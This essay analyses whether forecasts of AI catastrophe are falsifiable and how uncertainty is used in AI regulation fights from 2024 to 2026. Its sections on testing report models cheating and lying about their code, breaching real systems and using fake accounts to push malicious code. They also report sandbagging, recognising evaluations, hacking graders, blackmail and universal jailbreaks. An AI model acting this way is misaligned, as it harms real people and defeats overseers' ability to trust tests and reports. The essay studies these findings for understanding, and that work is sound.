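The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a scientific theory has to rule something out. "All swans are white" rules out black swans, so one black swan refutes it. Popper later contrasted Einstein's theory of gravity with the psychology of Alfred Adler, which explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Einstein's theory predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, and astronomers could have measured a different angle. An Adlerian could say that a man who drowned a child and a man who died saving one both felt inferior and needed to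 prove their daring. Popper concluded that no behaviour could count against such a theory.

Popper thought that an unfalsifiable claim could still be true. For example, "there is a black swan somewhere" is true, but no search could refute it while some lake remained unvisited.

People who call a forecast of AI catastrophe unfalsifiable may mean any of four things:

- No observation could ever count against it. This is the strict meaning, and it fits only vague versions such as "AI will destroy us some day". "AI will kill everyone by 2100" is false if anyone is alive in 2101.
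- No observation could count against it before the disaster. The claim is then very hard to check, which is a serious problem for a legislator but a different one.
- The people who believe it haven't named a test. Someone else might still find one.
- They explain away their failed predictions. Only their record can show whether this is true.

A forecast that an event has a 20% chance of happening is compatible with either outcome. People can check a forecaster's accuracy over hundreds of such forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they can hardly do so when the forecast is about a single unprecedented event.

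### Barnett's complaint about MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, announced in 2024 that it would campaign for a halt to frontier AI development. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett responded that people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80% without a global pause, while he put it below 20%. He complained that they argued by analogy and rarely predicted anything new about the years before the predicted disaster. He thought that if their model of the world justified so much confidence, it should also produce predictions that others could check in advance.

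Yudkowsky answered this kind of complaint by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the path to them. Barnett called that a cop-out, and other readers defended Yudkowsky with examples. One was a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute, which will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can say exactly when. Another was a chess program that is sure to beat an amateur, though nobody can predict its moves.

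These examples show that Yudkowsky could be right, but they also support Barnett's side. Physicists know the half-life because they have watched many of these atoms, and their theory predicts that half of a sample will have decayed after a minute. The chess example assumes a single opponent that wants to win a game with one winner, and part of the dispute is whether AI will be like that.

Kokotajlo thinks that extinction or something comparably bad is more likely than not, but Barnett said he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years. So Barnett's complaint was mainly that MIRI had named no tests of its claims, which doesn't show that no such tests exist.

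Kokotajlo replied that falsifiability is symmetric. Suppose two theories predict the same events until 2035, when only one predicts a catastrophe. Nothing before 2035 can favour either, so anyone who rejects the catastrophe theory as untestable should reject the other too. Another reader disagreed, arguing that no finite wait refutes "Jesus will return", but his arrival would refute "Jesus will never return".

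The religious example is logically sound. By Popper's standard, "AI will never cause a catastrophe" is more falsifiable than an undated warning that it will, although only a catastrophe could refute it. But Kokotajlo is right about evidence, because an observation favours a theory over its rival only if the theory made that observation more likely than the rival did.

Suppose a legislator thinks a type of AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Evaluators run a shutdown test that the AI would pass 30% of the time if it were dangerous and 60% if it were safe. A pass lowers the probability of danger from 50% to 33%, and a failure raises it to 64%. Anyone who would count a failure as evidence of danger therefore has to count a pass as evidence of safety. Similarly, if people at MIRI have become more confident of catastrophe because of what they have seen, they should be able to say what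 would have made them less confident.

### The Mechanize essay, argument by argument

Barnett returned to the subject in November 2025 with his co-founders at Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Barnett and his co-founders open by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world, which makes their stake in the dispute plain.

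The book argues that AIs trained by methods like today's will develop preferences very different from ours, and will kill everyone as a side effect once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues object that the chapter making this case contains two long pieces of fiction and effectively no empirical research. They want a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, and don't require a hostile superintelligence as proof. Some readers answered that a logical argument can be valid without data, and that an AI might not deceive its trainers until it was capable enough. Both points are fair, but they support caution better than near-certainty. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a reply to the essay posted on an effective altruism forum, accepts the demand for testable predictions.

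Yudkowsky and Soares list real misbehaviour in an online appendix, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and antisemitic outbursts by the chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues reply that these failings are human, not alien. But a reader pointed out that an AI with human failings could still be dangerous, as a selfish person with superhuman abilities would be. "Human drives" could also explain almost any misbehaviour, since people have done almost everything bad that an AI might do. When the book cites stranger behaviour, which models show under prompts designed to confuse them, Barnett and colleagues say that a superintelligent AI needn't face such prompts, which leaves little that could count against their own view.

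Barnett and colleagues also argue that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence because its developer trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting a colleague who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. A job interview is a closer comparison. Most candidates are friendly in interviews, so an employer learns more from how they behaved when they weren't trying to get the job. This supports looking for evidence that training couldn't easily have produced, rather than ignoring evidence altogether.

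Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining away surprises. Neither expected today's language models or how easy it would be to make them friendly, yet they say their theory was always compatible with both. The defence is that a chatbot's behaviour doesn't refute a prediction about superintelligence. That is logically correct, but a forecaster who was surprised by the intermediate stage should lose some confidence about the next one.

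The book compares training an AI to evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who use contraception. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can change only the genome, while training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is more like raising a child in a culture that condemns lending at interest, where the child will predictably learn to condemn it. This is a good reason to expect closer control than evolution had, but it doesn't show what an AI will do in new situations, because two networks can behave identically in training for different reasons and then act differently elsewhere.

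The last major dispute is over whether people will get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to take over, but the methods have to work on one that could. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs are like Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which can't take over the world either. During that period, developers could find and fix problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Barnett and colleagues' argument works if problems appear early, and evaluators can partly check whether they do.

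### The same test for the other side

The same four questions should be asked of the claim that advanced AI will be safe. A catastrophe would refute it, but too late to be useful. Barnett and colleagues name no finding that would make them give it up, and people who hold it can dismiss each bad test result as artificial. A more testable claim would be that serious problems will appear in weaker models first and that developers will fix them within a version or two. Repeated failures without warning would count against that claim.

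The claim that "regulation will cost us the lead" is usually even harder to test, because people who make it seldom specify which rule, how much of the lead or by when. They can blame the rule if the lead shrinks, or say the lead would have grown faster without the rule if it grows. A company could have made the claim testable in 2025 by predicting that SB 53 would halve America's lead over China on a named benchmark within two years. Even if the lead had then halved, a change in chip supply might have been the cause.

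### Dangerous abilities

A catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, and evaluators can study some of them separately. The easiest to study is whether models have dangerous abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports that AISI found models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology. This is evidence against the view that such abilities are science fiction, although knowing chemistry is only part of making a weapon.

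Other results favour the sceptics. Epoch AI's June 2026 findings on the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview were mixed. After tests in September, METR (2026) concluded that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was substantially better at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

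### Misbehaviour in tests and outside them

AISI's 2025 findings were also fairly reassuring about what models do unprompted. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that some models could deliberately do badly on a test when told to, but that AISI had no evidence of models spontaneously doing this or trying to copy themselves.

The results from 2026 were worse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five frontier models on hacking tasks and caught all of them cheating, and that most did not admit it when asked. AISI had accidentally made one model's task impossible. AISI says the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the testing system and set off a security alert, but did no damage.

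In July, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

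Sceptics often say that a model misbehaves in tests because it treats them as a game. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found some support for this when they recreated the test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. The sceptics' explanation isn't very reassuring, because a model that mistakes real people for part of a game could still harm them.

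Incidents this serious still seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, which was wrong because of a configuration error. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This favours the sceptics, but it does not imply a failure rate of four in 481 million, because in most of those transcripts the model probably had no comparable opportunity. Anthropic's first, smaller search had also missed one of the four cases.

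### Safeguards

AI safeguards have become stronger but are still not secure. In 2025 AISI's testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, compared with minutes for an earlier generation of models. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government press release, calls this roughly a 40-fold improvement. But the testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Both sceptics and safety advocates can therefore cite the result accurately, the former for the improvement and the latter for the remaining failures.

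### What a good result is worth

Some test results improve sharply from one model to the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from an unfinished benchmark that gives models chances to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. This looks like good evidence for Barnett and colleagues, since a problem that was common in other models was much rarer in a new one. However, in some of the cases where Fable 5.2 still cheated, it lied about what its code did.

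Newer models may recognise the tests, which makes claims of catastrophe harder to test. 凤凰网科技 reports AISI's December 2026 finding that, in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this possibility without believing it or behaving differently because of it. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice the test.

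Three pieces of work from November bear on this:

- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study published by OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. This favours the sceptics, because it suggests that tests can exaggerate bad behaviour.
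- peralice also added a line to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating on that task fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's went only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative.
- cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, but gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

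Test awareness makes both passes and failures less informative. In the earlier example, a dangerous AI passed the shutdown test 30% of the time. If it recognised the test and passed 55% of the time instead, a pass would lower the probability of danger only from 50% to 48%, and a failure would raise it only to 53%. Test awareness also lets sceptics dismiss every failure as artificial and pessimists dismiss every pass as a disguise, while each side accepts the results that suit it. Comparing a model's behaviour in tests and in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is a way to find out which side is right about that model.

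### Forecasters who looked for a decisive test

The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates of 20% and 0.12% came from an attempt to find evidence that would settle the argument. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that in April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 worried experts and 11 sceptics work together for eight weeks. They recruited the worried experts through staff at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder, and the wider effective altruism community, so these experts weren't a random sample of AI researchers.

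The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried expert spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but neither had changed its estimates much. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI after GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

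Participants also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. This is an average over both possible answers, so a surprising answer could move people further, and several questions together might do more than one. Still, the small expected change supports the complaint that little evidence available before a disaster would settle the matter.

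The groups also wanted different evidence, so a result that persuaded one might not persuade the other. Sceptics would respond most to lethal new technologies or to AI that visibly sought power, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment research.

The sceptics and the worried group disagreed less about whether AI would ever go badly wrong than about when. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", so even people classed as sceptics might support some precautions.

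*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) later presented the work in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The original forecasts predate all the test results from 2025 and 2026. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether those results had changed their views more than they expected.

### What nobody can test yet

Evaluators can already test what a model can do, how it behaves in a given setting and how strong a given safeguard is. They can also begin to test whether good behaviour in tests carries over to real use. But nobody can yet test whether an AI that behaves well while people can stop it would still behave well once they couldn't, because no AI exists that people can't stop. Nor can anyone run a trial of whether society would recover from losing control of AI.

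The dispute over whether people get only one try is partly testable. Evaluators could record every serious failure, whether weaker models had shown it first, and how many versions the developer needed to fix it. Barnett and colleagues would have a stronger case if most failures gave early warning and the repairs held up in real use, while Yudkowsky and Soares would have a stronger case if new failures kept appearing without warning. Neither result would establish whether the chance of catastrophe is 20% or 0.12%.

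## Who gains from stressing uncertainty at the end of 2026

Since Newsom's veto in September 2024, politicians have passed some rules on frontier models, weakened others and blocked a few, without waiting for better tests. An outcome counts here as a gain from stressing uncertainty if doubt about the risk was a stated reason for it and plausibly affected the result. The stated reasons are on record, but it is harder to judge whether they mattered, because officials usually give several at once.

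Either side can gain from stressing uncertainty. A company gains if a governor vetoes a bill because the danger is unproven, and a safety advocate gains if a legislature makes companies report on their models because nobody knows how dangerous the models are.

### Five decisions since the veto

| Measure | Decision |
|---|---|
| Ten-year federal freeze on state AI rules | The US Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025, by 99 votes to 1 |
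| EU duties for models with "systemic risk" | Took effect on schedule in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 |
| Executive order against state AI laws | President Trump signed it in December 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating a weaker version |

Both sides of the fight over SB 53 gained from stressing uncertainty. The bill's supporters followed the California working group, which had argued that poorly understood risks were a reason to make companies disclose more. But the law left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its annual audits and its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. These were the kind of requirements that critics had called excessive for a hypothetical danger. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern in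 other states up to June 2026. The strictest bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the law would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. The law therefore changed less than its supporters might have hoped, but it made the companies' promises enforceable. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law. The accusation may be wrong, but if OpenAI had broken a purely voluntary policy, there would have been no law to enforce.

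New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul's version dropped the ban and copied much of California's approach. She justified the changes mainly as a way to give the two states a common standard. It is therefore hard to attribute them directly to the sceptics, though the sceptics had helped shape the California law.

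Supporters of the ten-year freeze on state rules argued mostly that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei opposed the freeze in a New York Times essay in June 2025 and asked Congress for transparency rules instead. Uncertainty is a good argument against a freeze that long, because nobody knows what AI could do in ten years. But many senators had more ordinary aims, such as protecting children, artists and the powers of the states, and the freeze would probably have failed without any mention of catastrophe.

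The executive order was meant to do something similar without Congress. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. Its stated reason was again the burden of many different rules, not doubt about the danger. Overriding state laws, which lawyers call preemption, requires an act of Congress or a court ruling, so the order couldn't repeal them, and SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order.

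The European Union puts more of the burden of proof on developers. Its AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to things such as public health or safety. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but unless it can substantiate the argument, it must still test the model, reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

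In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI Act, saying its rules were unclear and complicated. The European Commission refused. That November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, partly because technical standards weren't ready, but it did not propose delaying the systemic-risk duties. The uncertainty that helped delay the rules was about how to comply with them, not about how dangerous AI is.

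### Money in the midterms

Both camps also spent heavily on the American midterm elections of November 2026. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose what it saw as excessive state rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, Bond and McDaniel (2026) described the contest as reflecting the industry's own divisions.

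One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Some of the ads against him attacked his past work for the data company Palantir instead of his views on AI. Those ads didn't argue that the risk is speculative, so that argument can't explain any votes they changed. The spending can still help the argument indirectly, because other legislators may decide that an AI safety bill isn't worth an expensive campaign against them.

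*Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that directors of another group, Innovation Council Action, include executives at Sacks's venture capital firm and an apparent consultant who oversees Vice President Vance's relations with donors. Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking political advantage from fear, so his firm's links to a political group are relevant, though they don't show he is wrong.

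Democrats won both houses of Congress. The technology journalist Casey Newton concluded that the pro-AI groups and Elon Musk had got almost nothing for their spending, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Voters also approved bans or restrictions on data centres in at least 38 places.

The election result doesn't show what voters think about catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. People can also oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without having a view on extinction. The election shows that money couldn't protect the industry from a bad year for Republicans, but it is also poor evidence that Anthropic's $20 million achieved anything.

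### The clash of September 2026

The argument became national news two months before the vote, when Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off a week of warnings from AI company staff. On September 10, reporters asked Trump whether he was concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and he answered "No, I don't have any" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He worried instead about losing to China and put the American lead at about a year.

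That weekend Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because developers could have done little with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Trying to solve their alignment problems felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he argued, models were capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

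Amodei had changed his mind because AI was speeding up the research that produces better AI, and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. He described those models as a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He granted that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm could be capable of taking over the internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

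A sceptic can fairly call this forecast speculative, since Amodei extrapolated from an observed incident to a more capable system. But it has a date and describes an ability, so it is much easier to check than a warning about the end of the century. Evaluators could test the ability on a closed network before September 2027. If models at that time fell far short, Amodei should become less worried about the pace of progress.

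Other company leaders quickly agreed with him. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman said OpenAI also wanted to pace the frontier, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*. Altman then said that pacing did not mean stopping, only that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". That promise is hard to verify because outsiders don't know how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone.

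Trump called the warnings part of "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that only China was happy about. Vance instead told the companies that if they were building Frankenstein, they should stop, not ask the government for regulation. Barack Obama wrote that AI's potential impact was not overhyped and that voluntary standards from a handful of companies wouldn't be enough.

The polls from that period that Hashim and colleagues collected were bad for Trump's position:

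- 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought it almost certain.
- 60% thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers, rising to 65% among swing voters.
- 60% wanted to slow AI down to make sure it was safe, even if China got ahead.
- AI nevertheless ranked only 22nd among the issues voters considered most important.

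These figures don't measure how dangerous AI is, and people answered during weeks of alarming news. But they suggest that the charge of corporate hype had not persuaded most voters. Because the issue ranked low, few people would change their vote over it, so a politician might ignore even a majority that large.

### From "uncertain" to "false"

Trump's answer on extinction went further than sceptics had in 2024. Lofgren, Casado, and Narayanan and Kapoor mostly argued that nobody had shown the risk to be large. Having no concerns at all implies that the risk is negligible, which also needs evidence, and Trump can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk if forecasters can't.

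He was also less sceptical of forecasts about China. He wanted to base policy on the claim that losing its lead would leave America "in a very bad position", which is a prediction of an uncertain harm. Safety advocates complain about this kind of selective doubt.

Other opponents haven't gone as far as Trump. Sacks, who had told the companies to slow down if they were frightened, accused them of using the danger to get regulation they liked, which they could do whether or not the danger was real. In his remark about Frankenstein, Vance even accepted the danger for the sake of argument. Neither man needed to claim that catastrophe was impossible, because each could say the companies should deal with the danger themselves.

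Trump's administration also acted as if the danger might be real. Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation, but he gave no details and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Later that month the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. By early October it had set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). Trump also unveiled a voluntary safety pact for AI companies, which he called "morally binding".

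Opponents of AI regulation may have a political reason to stop stressing uncertainty. Calling the risks uncertain can reassure an official who thinks restrictions need proof, but it does little to reassure a worried voter. A passenger who hears that nobody knows whether the plane is safe will probably get off. Once the public is afraid, opponents may do better by denying the danger or attacking the people who warn of it.

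The change is clearest in the White House's public statements. Some Republicans in Congress moved the other way. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Two years earlier, the shutdown requirement in SB 1047 had been one of the most ridiculed parts of the bill.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, points out that the 37-page draft never names the company, but an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that it represented the company's proposals. The draft was unfinished, and its findings section, where a bill usually explains how serious the problem is, was empty.

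Under the draft, large developers would have to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents, and outside evaluators would assess their models every 180 days. If an evaluator found an imminent danger, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

The controversy was mostly about what the department would have to show. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk had to be "foreseeable and imminent". It also had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

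If the evidence stayed unclear, the Commerce Department would lose and the model would stay available. This is a form of Rule A, from the earlier discussion of precaution, which gives the developer the benefit of the doubt. The word "imminent" makes the test especially hard to meet. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can guide a novice through most of the work of making a dangerous virus. An attack is foreseeable, but a judge might well decide that it isn't imminent if nobody is known to be planning one and the work would take a year. By the time the police found a plot, the plotters might already have the instructions.

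A test based on likelihood can also give odd results when the possible harms differ greatly in size. If a judge read the draft as requiring the harm to be more likely than not, the court could block a model with a 60% chance of causing 60 deaths (36 on average) but not one with a 10% chance of causing 10,000 deaths (1,000 on average).

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI policy publication Transformer, describes other provisions that favour the developer. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A sensible judge would presumably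 consider that anyway, but the developer's lawyers could argue that Congress left it out on purpose.

The department would probably get most of its evidence from the evaluators, whom the developer would choose and pay. The draft forbade payment that depended on the result, but it set no standards for evaluators and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The department would therefore have the burden of proof while depending on evidence from people the developer could replace.

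### The FRONTIER Act as a comparison

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. The act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft they published in June. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the June version required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The 2025 freeze, by contrast, would have overridden state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

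*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a supporter's section-by-section reading, judged the June draft the best-drafted federal AI bill so far. Hashim likewise thinks the FRONTIER Act is much stronger than Anthropic's proposal. The act sets requirements for evaluators. It also overrides state laws such as SB 53 and RAISE, but it doesn't try to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought Anthropic's version would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than existing law does.

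Hashim grants that Anthropic's draft was better in some respects, with good rules on security and coverage of models that escape containment or automate AI research. But it gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards later for what counts as a safe model. With state laws overridden, only Congress could have tightened the rules. That fits badly with Anthropic's view that AI is changing faster than legislatures can follow, which Amodei had set out in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

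### Anthropic's defence and revision

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the company wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, but that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. He agreed that the bar for using it couldn't be so high that the government never did.

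It is reasonable to fear that an official who could stop any model on suspicion might use that power against a company the president disliked. Anthropic had direct experience of a hostile government, because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the Pentagon could use its models. A judge is an obvious protection, and even someone who doubts Anthropic's good faith should want one.

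Cimino compared the proposed procedure to emergency powers over workplace safety and chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that the comparison counts against the draft, because the workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wants a dangerous model taken down before the case is argued in court. He says this already happens, but without a proper procedure, and cites Claude Fable 5 as an example.

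A law could meet both concerns by requiring more evidence for longer restrictions. A judge might grant a two-week suspension if an evaluator had credible evidence of serious danger, but require much stronger evidence for anything longer. The developer would lose a little revenue if the alarm was false, and the government couldn't keep a model off the market merely by saying it was worried.

Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the threshold for the size of the harm directly from California law. The figures match those in SB 53, but that law uses them to define the "foreseeable and material" risks that a developer must assess and disclose. Anthropic's draft used them to define what a court could stop, and replaced "material" with "imminent". A high threshold does less damage in a reporting law, because the developer can release the model whether or not the risk meets it.

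The draft also seems at odds with Anthropic's own conduct. The company had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 merely because it couldn't rule out a danger. Under the draft, a government with only that justification would have lost in court. The cases differ, since adding filters is much less burdensome than withdrawing a model. But Anthropic was treating uncertainty as a reason for its own caution while asking Congress to treat it as a reason for the government to hold back.

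Anthropic had done something similar in 2024. In its letter proposing amendments to SB 1047, it called AI catastrophes "still hypothetical" when arguing against enforcement before any harm (quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*). According to Quartz (2026), by June 2026 Anthropic wanted to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation" and said state rules should stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal. The October draft did not match that promise well.

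Cimino promised to revise the language on state laws and said it was probably time to re-examine the risk thresholds. He offered only further discussion of the standard for blocking a model. Amodei went further on state laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30. He now wanted any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with this and with Amodei's view that obeying a safety law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

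The essay also proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These limits would apply before anyone had proved the process dangerous, so they are more precautionary than anything Cimino had defended in October. Public criticism probably helped change the company's position, although Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September.

### Who has gained

Opponents of regulation have the strongest claim to have gained from stressing uncertainty in fights over restricting model releases. Newsom's veto stopped SB 1047, and neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act revived its ban on dangerous releases. Newsom gave doubt about the risk as one reason for the veto, though his complaint about the bill's scope seems to have mattered more. But opponents failed to turn doubt into a general bar on AI rules. The Senate rejected the ten-year freeze on state AI laws almost unanimously,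 and the executive order left those laws in place.

It is harder to establish that the companies issuing warnings gain from them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. The company was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. A company in first place benefits if everyone slows down together, so Karpf doesn't want the industry to police itself.

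He gives a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but a company can stand to gain from an outcome and still not get it. None of the five decisions gave the companies a licensing system or an exemption from antitrust law. SB 53 turned their existing practices into legal duties, which gives them a modest advantage over a rival that would have to start from nothing. But Anthropic's warnings have also brought it hostility from the White House. If Congress had passed the October draft, the charge would be much stronger, because the company would have gained both a reputation for caution and a law that made its models hard to block.

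Safety advocates have gained disclosure rules in California, New York and the European Union, where developers must now, or will soon have to, tell officials or the public more about dangerous models. Uncertainty was a central argument for these rules, at least in California. The disclosures are valuable because they may show whether stronger rules are needed. But advocates who wanted governments to be able to stop a dangerous model have gained much less, and many of the measures they did get resemble what companies were already doing.

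On this record, who gains from stressing uncertainty seems to depend on where the decision is made and who has the burden of proof there. Doubt helps a developer in court, because the other side has to prove its case. It helps regulators in Europe once a model passes the computing threshold, because the developer then has to show that the model is an exception. A legislature considering a cheap reporting rule can treat ignorance as a reason to pass it, whereas a governor considering a ban on release may treat the same ignorance as a reason to veto it. Among worried voters, doubt seems to help whoever asks for caution.

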